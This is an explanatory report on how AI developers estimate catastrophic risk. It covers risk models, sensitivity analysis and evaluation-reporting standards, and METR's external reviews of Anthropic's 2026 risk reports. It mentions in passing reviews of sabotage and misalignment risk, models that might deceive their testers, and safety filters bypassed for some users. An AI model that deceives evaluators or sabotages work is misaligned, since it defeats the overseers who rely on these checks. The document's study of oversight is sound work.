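Governments have so far concentrated on research. Singapore convened scientists, developers and officials in May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. It says that companies and governments may find it in their own interest to cooperate on risk thresholds, even with competitors, and that AI developers do not yet widely use the structured techniques of fields such as nuclear safety.

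Casper and Mindermann's most practical suggestion for comparison is that each evaluation report should document the system version, the test environment, the task, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. If developers did this, an analyst could at least tell whether two test scores were comparable before putting them into a risk model. Their report sets out research priorities and does not bind anyone.

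### Questions the experts left open

The workshop's participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. If one team models an attack with a fault tree and another models it with a Bayesian network, comparing their results is itself a research problem. Jackson and colleagues expect a system for enforcing limits set in advance would need simpler, more repeatable models than a system for exploring what might go wrong.

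Another open question is how to handle inputs that rise and fall together. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current risk models assume no links, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack has four steps, and analysts think an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with a 60% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is 40%, and treating the steps as independent gives a 2.6% chance that all four succeed. But a strong system is strong at every step, so the correct figure is the average of 0.6⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 6.6%. Two developers could agree on every input and still publish figures that differ by a factor of 2.5 because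 only one of them accounted for this link between the steps.

Researchers can validate parts of a risk model with uplift studies, which measure how much better novices perform a task with AI help than without it. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, an uplift study could test that estimate. The participants did not settle how much such evidence would justify using a risk model to make decisions.

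Participants also debated who should build and maintain the models. Some wanted developers to produce at least the basic models, and outside evaluators to challenge and extend them with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. Participants also liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would combine models from several independent groups, but they noted that governments had put political pressure on the climate panel. Most agreed that a new AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update, even if none is scheduled.

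### An exercise with a fictional model

Developers could test a draft method now by each using it to estimate the risk of the same fictional AI model. A government AI institute could write a file on the model, with its test scores, number of users, safeguards and incident record, and a description of rival models. No company would have to reveal trade secrets, and none would have a product to protect, though each might still want to defend the method it uses for its own products.

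The developers would submit sealed estimates for perhaps three scenarios. In the first round, each would use its own method and assumptions. In the second, they would all use the same definitions, baseline, expert protocol and rules for safeguards. Suppose the first estimates run from 2 to 600 in a million per year, and the second from 20 to 200. Shared rules would have cut the spread from 300-fold to tenfold, and regulators would know not to read much into a tenfold gap between two real products. In a third round, the organisers could let developers choose one input at a time for themselves, to see which input caused the most disagreement.

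The exercise would reveal more if each developer entered two teams that worked separately, which would help distinguish differences between methods from differences between analysts. The file could also describe a second model, identical to the first except that its safeguards fail twice as often, to check that every method rates it as more dangerous. Somewhere in its details, the file could mention a group of users whose conversations bypass the safety filters, as those of Anthropic's contractors did, to test which teams notice.

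A fictional model has no true risk, so the exercise would measure agreement between teams but not accuracy. The organisers could partly test accuracy by asking each team to predict the result of a real but unpublished uplift study. A team whose prediction was far off would have reason to doubt its other estimates.

The work would be difficult. SaferAI could cover only one of its nine scenarios with human experts, and if every developer needed its own panel, developers would soon compete for the same specialists.

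### The case against one method

Developers who all use the same method will share its mistakes. If the official scenario list omits a route to catastrophe, every company's estimate will leave it out, and the agreement between estimates will make them look more reliable than they are. With separate methods, at least one company might include the missing route, and the difference between estimates would prompt questions.

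An early standard may also preserve a poor method. Companies would train staff and build software around it, and regulators would be reluctant to lose the ability to compare new figures with old ones. Revision can be slow even in an established field. The nuclear standard went from 2013 to 2022 without a substantial overhaul. Workshop participants already worried that AI risk modelling had too few resources to keep up with new dangers. The vagueness of the EU code has an advantage here, because what counts as "state of the art" can improve without anyone rewriting the code.

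Each developer could publish two figures, one from a common method and one from its own. Readers would use the first to compare companies and the second to see what the common method might have missed. If a developer reported 40 in a million with the common method and 400 in a million with its own, it would have to explain the difference. A regulator could apply its limit to the higher figure, so that a company would gain nothing by devising a more lenient method.

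At the workshop, a consensus was emerging that the field should expect several models, not one, which supports this approach. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Two models may also show the same safeguard to be the most helpful even if their totals differ widely.

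The nuclear standard addresses the worry about freezing a method too early. Since 2022 it has included requirements for judging newly developed methods. Its committee can also issue a "case", an alternative set of requirements that companies may try before the committee decides whether to include them in the standard. The committee issued one for earthquake analysis in 2017. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter likewise recommended regular reviews, for example every two years.

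Publishing one figure from a developer's own method and another from the common method gives less protection against errors when both depend on the same evidence. If both methods use the same crime statistics and safeguard tests, comparing the figures won't reveal an error in the statistics or the tests, because it will affect both figures.

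## Publishing the assumptions and sensitivity tests behind an estimate

A developer that publishes the crime statistics behind its estimate, and shows how it used them, gives outsiders a chance to find the errors.

In the invented extortion example, analysts put the expected yearly damage at $234 million if criminals had full use of a new AI model. They multiplied 260 criminal groups by 0.6 attempts per group a year, a 3% success rate and $50 million per success. A critic who sees only the total can say it looks too low but can't tell which assumption to dispute. If the analysts publish the inputs too, the critic can argue that 3% is too low and offer evidence about real break-ins.

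SaferAI published its tentative figures on cyberattacks partly to help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Murray and colleagues think this is impossible with qualitative assessments alone. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues imagine a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the yearly figures show no change. The analysts would know they had to review the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise could fit almost any result.

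### What has to come with the number

Some details may be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Leaving those aside, a critic of the extortion estimate would need six things.

| What the developer publishes | In the extortion example | What a critic can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the scenario | The four factors and the steps of an attack | Point out a missing step |
| Inputs and their sources | The number of groups, and the crime survey behind it | Check the survey or find a better one |
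| Experts' judgements and reasons | Why they raised the success rate from 2% to 3% | Dispute the reasoning |
| Code | The program that runs the simulation | Rerun it and look for mistakes |
| A distribution of results | The share of runs above $500 million | See how likely the damage is to exceed a limit |
| A list of omissions | No allowance for better defences | Judge whether the total is too high or too low |

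SaferAI's report on cyberattacks includes the experts' reasoning and an example risk model. When the report came out, SaferAI had not yet released the code for its simulated experts.

Even with a source and a range, readers may not know how far to trust an input. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) recommends a notation called NUSAP, which gives five things for each quantity: the numeral, its unit, its spread, an expert assessment of its reliability, and a "pedigree" that scores how people arrived at the number. One pedigree scale runs from a large sample of direct measurements down to "crude speculation". Two developers could both give a success rate of 3% with a range of 1% to 9%, one from police records and the other from a guess, and the pedigree would show the difference.

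The UK government wrote its guidance on analytical models after an expensive failure in 2012, when it cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists problems including inadequate quality assurance and an understated figure for the capital that bidders had to provide. A review of models across government followed, and in 2015 officials issued the guidance, known as the AQuA Book.

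The current edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) recommends keeping a log that records each assumption's effect and reliability, the reason for it, and who made it and signed it off. It also says that someone independent of the analyst must check every analysis. The checks include verification, which tests whether the analysis meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. In the extortion example, verification would catch a multiplication error, while validation would test whether the yearly damage from one crime is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release an AI model.

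UK government departments have been slow to open their models to the public. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found no public information about 45 of the 75 models it checked, all of which departments considered critical to their business. In the cases it studied closely, departments generally presented a single best estimate, and any analysis of uncertainty was often basic.

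### Testing the extortion estimate

An uncertainty analysis shows how uncertain a result is, and a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause that uncertainty. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers often confuse the two. SaferAI's Monte Carlo simulations are an uncertainty analysis.

The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one input from its lowest to its highest plausible value while the others stay at their best guesses. The results below use invented ranges for the extortion example.

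| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Total yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 1% to 9% | $78 million to $702 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.2 | $117 million to $468 million |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $30 million to $80 million | $140 million to $374 million |
| Number of groups | 260 | 200 to 340 | $180 million to $306 million |

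The success rate is the best input for a critic to challenge first. Raising the number of groups to 340 would add $72 million to the total, while raising the success rate to 9% would add $468 million. Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the total, but the success rate matters most because the experts know least about it.

The developer can use the table to decide what to study next. If an experiment narrowed the estimated success rate to between 2% and 4%, varying it within that range would move the total only between $156 million and $312 million. The number of attempts would then be the largest source of uncertainty.

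The table is misleading if its ranges are wrong. If a developer gave the success rate as 2.5% to 3.5%, it would look like the least important input, and critics might waste their time checking the number of criminal groups. Critics therefore need to see the evidence for each range as well as for each best guess.

### When inputs change together

Changing one input at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the limit is $600 million a year. Raising the success rate to 5% adds $156 million, which brings the total to $390 million, and raising the number of attempts to one per group has the same effect. Making both changes brings the total to $650 million, which is over the limit, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Adding the two separate increases would give only $546 million, and statisticians call the $104 million difference an interaction.

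Changing one input at a time misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, and this method traces a cross through the centre that never reaches the corners. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, the number SaferAI's ransomware experts had to estimate, it leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third relied on this method, although most of the models were clearly not simple enough for it to be safe.

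Variance-based methods change all the inputs together, usually over thousands of runs. They measure how much the estimate's variance, a measure of its spread, would fall on average if analysts learned the true value of one input. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the number of attempts is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2, with the other inputs fixed. The four possible totals are $39 million, $156 million, $351 million and $1,404 million. Learning the true success rate would remove 52% of the variance on average, and learning the number of attempts would remove 29%. The other 19% comes from the interaction between the two inputs. The highest total is twice the highest figure in the table above.

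Neither method tests the structure of the risk model. For example, the extortion model does not include a break-in at a software supplier that exposes a thousand customers at once, and analysts would not discover this omission by varying the model's four inputs.

### Cases in which people looked inside a model

Saltelli and colleagues describe the safety assessment of Yucca Mountain, a proposed burial site for American nuclear waste, drawing on a book by Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis. The assessment combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, which suggested a rate of about three metres a year. On this account, the modellers had treated the rock as uniform when water could run through cracks. Testing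 other values within the original range would not have revealed the problem, but because the range was stated, people could see that the new evidence contradicted it.

Saltelli and his co-authors propose "sensitivity auditing" to catch errors that a technical test misses. Its seven rules tell the auditor to:

- look out for models that serve to persuade or confuse;
- hunt for hidden assumptions;
- check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty;
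- find the sensitive assumptions before critics do;
- aim for transparency;
- make sure the model addresses the right problem;
- test all the assumptions together, with a focus on the main question.

They want people affected by a decision to take part, as well as specialists from several fields.

The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the observed link was causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 in total. Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind the figure, some of which the institute had not stated. Participants at a workshop, including the institute's own experts, found that the most influential assumptions were also among the weakest. Some of the most troublesome assumptions were in numbers that the institute had borrowed from other researchers,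 so even a careful check of its own calculation would have missed them.

Releasing a model's code also lets other people check an estimate by rerunning it. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim to predict deaths and demand for intensive care in the UK. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess" after the team released it. Stephen Eglen of Cambridge University reran the simulations. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that his numbers mostly differed from the originals by less than 5%, and that the differences arose partly because he used slightly different population data and averaged ten runs instead of relying on one.

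The headline results were therefore not an accident of the messy code. But Chawla, who wrote the Nature article, pointed out that rerunning a simulation doesn't test whether it is scientifically accurate. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), physicists at Edinburgh University, reproduced the March predictions and also compared them with what happened next. They concluded that the model would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher starting value for R0, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Outsiders could not have separated a poor input from a poor model in this way if they had seen only the predicted deaths.

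Some errors can be found without publication. While auditing one department's accounts for 2020–21, the National Audit Office found mistakes of £800 million and £45 million in two models that had not been independently verified. The department corrected them before it published the accounts. An auditor working in private can catch faulty arithmetic, but may not know enough about a specialist subject to challenge the assumptions.

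### Reporting the tests behind the inputs

Some inputs to an AI risk model depend on test scores, as they did in SaferAI's model. Readers can't judge an estimate that relies on a test score without knowing how the developer ran the test.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to report, among other things:

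- the exact version of the model and any safeguards active during the test;
- the number and type of questions, with an example;
- how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model;
- the uncertainty in the score, and how human experts did on the same test;
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Instead of publishing sensitive details, a developer can give them to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

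*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No developer gave an example question or specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

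OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It had used an easier version of the test, in which each question has one correct answer. It disclosed this but didn't explain how it might affect the result. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder version in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An analyst relying on the first result might have missed this improvement and left the estimated risk unchanged.

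Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

Poor reporting was still common in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results, so readers had no other party's results to check them against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's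 5% threshold about half the time.

Government testing bodies are working on shared expectations for what AI evaluators should disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department for an international network of these bodies, asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to give a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. An analyst who entered only the 83% into a risk model would leave that uncertainty out of the resulting estimate.

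### Detail and false authority

One objection to publishing all this is that pages of inputs, code and charts can make guesswork look like engineering. The word "Latinorum" in the title of the 2012 paper by Saltelli and colleagues comes from a novel in which a priest tries to confuse a parishioner with Latin. They think modellers sometimes use mathematics the same way, and they quote a 1981 warning that "judicious fiddling" can make a complex model produce almost any result while its structure and inputs still look plausible. Most readers will never check the material, and caveats tend to disappear as people repeat a figure.

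Developers can reduce this danger by putting the range and the known gaps next to the headline figure. "$234 million" implies three-digit precision that nobody has. It would be more honest to write "anywhere from about $40 million to $1.4 billion, not counting attacks through suppliers or improvements in defence". Journalists could still quote the middle of the range, but they would have to leave out part of the sentence.

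A wide range of estimates is unwelcome to anyone who needs a clear answer. Saltelli and colleagues warn that this tempts modellers to narrow their input ranges until the result looks useful. Readers can detect this false precision only if modellers publish their inputs.

Detail can also make people trust a figure less. The 2012 paper describes how researchers estimated the cost of a large nuclear accident and showed stakeholders the 30 steps and assumptions behind the estimate. Many stakeholders found the assumptions implausible or contentious, and the group largely rejected the model as a guide to policy.

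## Estimates by developers, reviewers and outside forecasters

Most readers of a risk estimate will never check its inputs, even if the developer publishes them in full, so they have to trust whoever made or reviewed the estimate. A developer knows its own systems best but benefits from a low figure. An outside reviewer benefits less but sees only what the developer chooses to show. Outside forecasters may have no ties to the developer, but they usually have no access to it either.

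### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". The fear is that AI will take over AI research or weapons design, and that dangerous abilities will then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing its entry-level researchers. The model had mastered most of the tests meant to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

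In its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but held that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

METR's main complaint was about the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

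Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one blank. METR, which had read only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed staff to change their answers.

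METR also pointed out that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating because its own tests showed the limits of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have rejected the rating based on Anthropic's report alone. The rating was probably right, but a reader in February could not have known that from the evidence Anthropic gave.

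The review exists in two versions. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would correct the report by acknowledging the blank answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR recommends the original, with good reason, since the updated version has no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. In March, METR had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Without the originals, the public record would understate how many mistakes the reviewers found.

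METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Those sections contained the rating that Anthropic later had to raise because of the missing filters.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Under its safety framework, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether the first condition is met, because a model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

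The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board, has also been able to request a review of any risk report since 29 April 2026. The Trust must approve the reviewers. After the August report came out, The Next Web noted that the Trust had not used its power to request a review.

The framework requires reviewers to have experience of testing for dangerous abilities and to know how such tests can mislead. They must have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their managers also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

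Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The reviewers receive the assessment within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A critical review could therefore arrive after the company has acted on the assessment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider an assessment, and may later require this.

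### Reviews of the August report

METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 67 days after the report. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November. Neither review covers chemical or biological weapons.

The November review resulted from a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

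This access mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is, broadly, that its models are improving at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

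METR staff also made their own estimate for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of them thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so two careful teams could disagree from the same evidence about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Under Anthropic's rules, the answer helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory.

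Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement about such questions. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The contrast with METR's figure supports METR's earlier doubts about relying on staff surveys, although a researcher's working speed is not the same as the rate at which models improve.

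METR's record as a reviewer is short. It begins in October 2025 with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and no catastrophe has tested any of METR's judgements. METR has, however, found errors that Anthropic then agreed to correct.

### A regulator with its own model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can estimate a reactor's risk without starting from the company's estimate, because it keeps its own computer model of each operating reactor, known as a SPAR (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk) model. The models follow common conventions and use industry-wide data on equipment failures, so differences between plants' results depend less on who did the modelling. NRC staff compare their results with the company's and look for the reasons behind large differences. The NRC still relies on the company for much of its information about the plant,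 such as how the pipes and cables run, so an error in the company's drawings could affect both models.

The NRC also has a procedure for settling disagreements. If its analysts think a safety failing deserves a white, yellow or red rating, they send the company their preliminary result and the reasons for it. The company can then present its own analysis in writing or at a meeting. NRC officials make the final decision, and the company has 30 days to appeal on limited grounds.

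In the invented reactor example, the diesel generator was broken for sixty days. The NRC uses its model to estimate that this raised core damage frequency by 16 in a million, which makes the finding yellow. The company replies that its mechanics could have got the generator running in time in half of all cases. If the NRC accepts this, the estimated increase falls to about 7 in a million and the finding becomes white. The dispute is then about spare parts and repair times, which both sides can investigate, and someone has the authority to settle it.

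METR has moved some way towards this role. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But when METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold for automated research, nobody outside Anthropic had the power to rule on it. An AI regulator would also struggle to keep its risk models up to date, because a developer may replace its best AI model within months, whereas a reactor may run for decades with the same basic design.

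### Forecasts from experts and from AI

Outside forecasters usually estimate the risk from AI as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, runs a standing panel of AI experts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel sees a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

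In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard that puts the same questions about similar events to four leading AI models and publishes the median of their forecasts. On 10 September the median was 0.01% for the next 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. These figures imply that the average yearly risk from the second year to 2030 is about fourteen times the risk in the first year. Forecasts for 2030 were typically about 40% higher on the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had forecast.

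AI models can answer hundreds of questions and update their answers whenever the news changes. In July 2026, one model matched the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on the institute's own benchmark. But forecasting records are based on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. Nobody yet knows whether skill on those questions carries over to predicting a catastrophe in 2050, and a few years without one would do little to settle the matter.

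The four models are not very independent of one another either. OpenAI made two and Anthropic made two, so they are forecasting a danger to which their own developers contribute. They were probably trained on much of the same text, including published human forecasts. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The expert panel's result also depends on which experts took part and what they were asked. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is about seventy times the panel's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030. People who study the same technology are unlikely to differ that much about one event, so the two groups probably had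 different events in mind.

### How "low" can be consistent with 25%

The best-known figures come from individuals, including Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Their figures are far more alarming than the company's rating of "low" for misalignment risk from its own models. The statements are about different things, so the difference need not reflect hypocrisy or confusion.

| Who | Event | Period | Whose AI | Estimate |
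|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August report | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models, after safeguards | Models in use in mid-July 2026 | Its own | "Low" |
| Expert panel | At least 10% of people die | By 2030; by 2050 | Everyone's | 0.3%; 2% |
| AI dashboard | At least 10% of people die | By 2030; by 2050 | Everyone's | 0.47%; 6% |
| Evan Hubinger | All humans die | Within a decade | Everyone's | More than 10% |
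| Dario Amodei | Extinction or a "catastrophic outcome", depending on the account | Next few decades | Everyone's | 25% |

Most of the danger in a ten-year forecast comes from AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. The risk over ten years is then about 10%, although a developer could fairly describe this year's risk as low. The forecast also includes other companies' models and their misuse by governments or criminals.

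Hubinger's work shows that the two kinds of judgement are compatible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models in summer 2025 as very low, and Hubinger co-wrote the internal review that accompanied it. Someone could accept that rating and still expect the models of 2032 to be extremely dangerous.

However, some of the figures do conflict. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade above 10%, while the panel puts the chance that more than a tenth of people die by 2050 at 2%. Different definitions can't explain this gap, because Hubinger's event would also count as the panel's and so can't be more likely.

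It is harder to tell whether Amodei also disagrees with the panel, because sources describe his estimate differently. The Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction, while Scribner reports a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". If he meant extinction, he is far more pessimistic than the panel, which gave a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. If he included outcomes in which few people die, such as a permanent dictatorship, his estimate might be compatible with the panel's. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives a figure of 10% to 20% himself, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

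None of these forecasts could replace a developer's own estimate. A regulator can't tell from a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 whether a company should release a particular model next week. The forecasts are more useful as a check on the total risk that developers report. If every developer reported a tiny risk while independent forecasters expected a substantial one, someone would have to explain where the remaining risk came from.

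### Paying the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on what happens when the people who check a company stop depending on it for business. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For these factories, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers published the results in 2013.

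Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers changed several things together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

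METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its reviews, which removes the most obvious pressure. But it needs Anthropic's permission to see confidential material, and a reviewer may fear losing access as Gujarat's auditors feared losing customers. A central pool could help with this too, if a regulator assigned the reviewers and if developers had to give them access.

The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because nobody can remeasure the chance of catastrophe the way a technician can remeasure smoke from a chimney. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk about auditing because the science of loss-of-control risk is so immature. Reviewers can still recheck many of the inputs without a theory of AI catastrophe, as METR did when it found the blank survey answer.

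### What independence costs

METR's critics doubt that it is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who live with its employees, but not those who are friends with them or share an office building with them.

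Stricter rules would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. The field is small, and someone who understands how a model might deceive its testers has often worked with people at the leading companies. An impartial outsider could miss what was wrong with a staff survey about replacing AI researchers.

Access has also come with conditions. Besides reviewing risk reports, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary (METR, 2026).

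| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research, May | Anthropic's report, some internal documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto |
| Review of misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could redact or veto |
| Review of automated research, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could say so |
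| Test of Mythos 5.2, November | The model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the text |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the May and October reviews. Its veto over the October review is hard to reconcile with its framework, which says that reviewers will be free to publish anything that isn't confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed their terms before the company announced better access, and they expect different terms in future. In November METR saw far more, and Anthropic had less control over METR's conclusions. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust.

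Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several organisations would make it easier to drop a reviewer with a conflict of interest, and would add expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity, which METR says it lacks.

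Reviews this thorough need many skilled people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn investigation, which focused on one kind of risk at one company, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it for four kinds of risk at five developers, twice a year, would occupy about two dozen full-time specialists, whom the developers would also be trying to hire.

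## What cannot be published: trade secrets, security and dangerous details

In autumn 2026, METR saw far more at Anthropic than the company allowed it to publish. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the redacted material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later, writing that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

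METR was still able to publish its main result, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, the redactions kept readers from checking that figure.

### Four reasons to withhold

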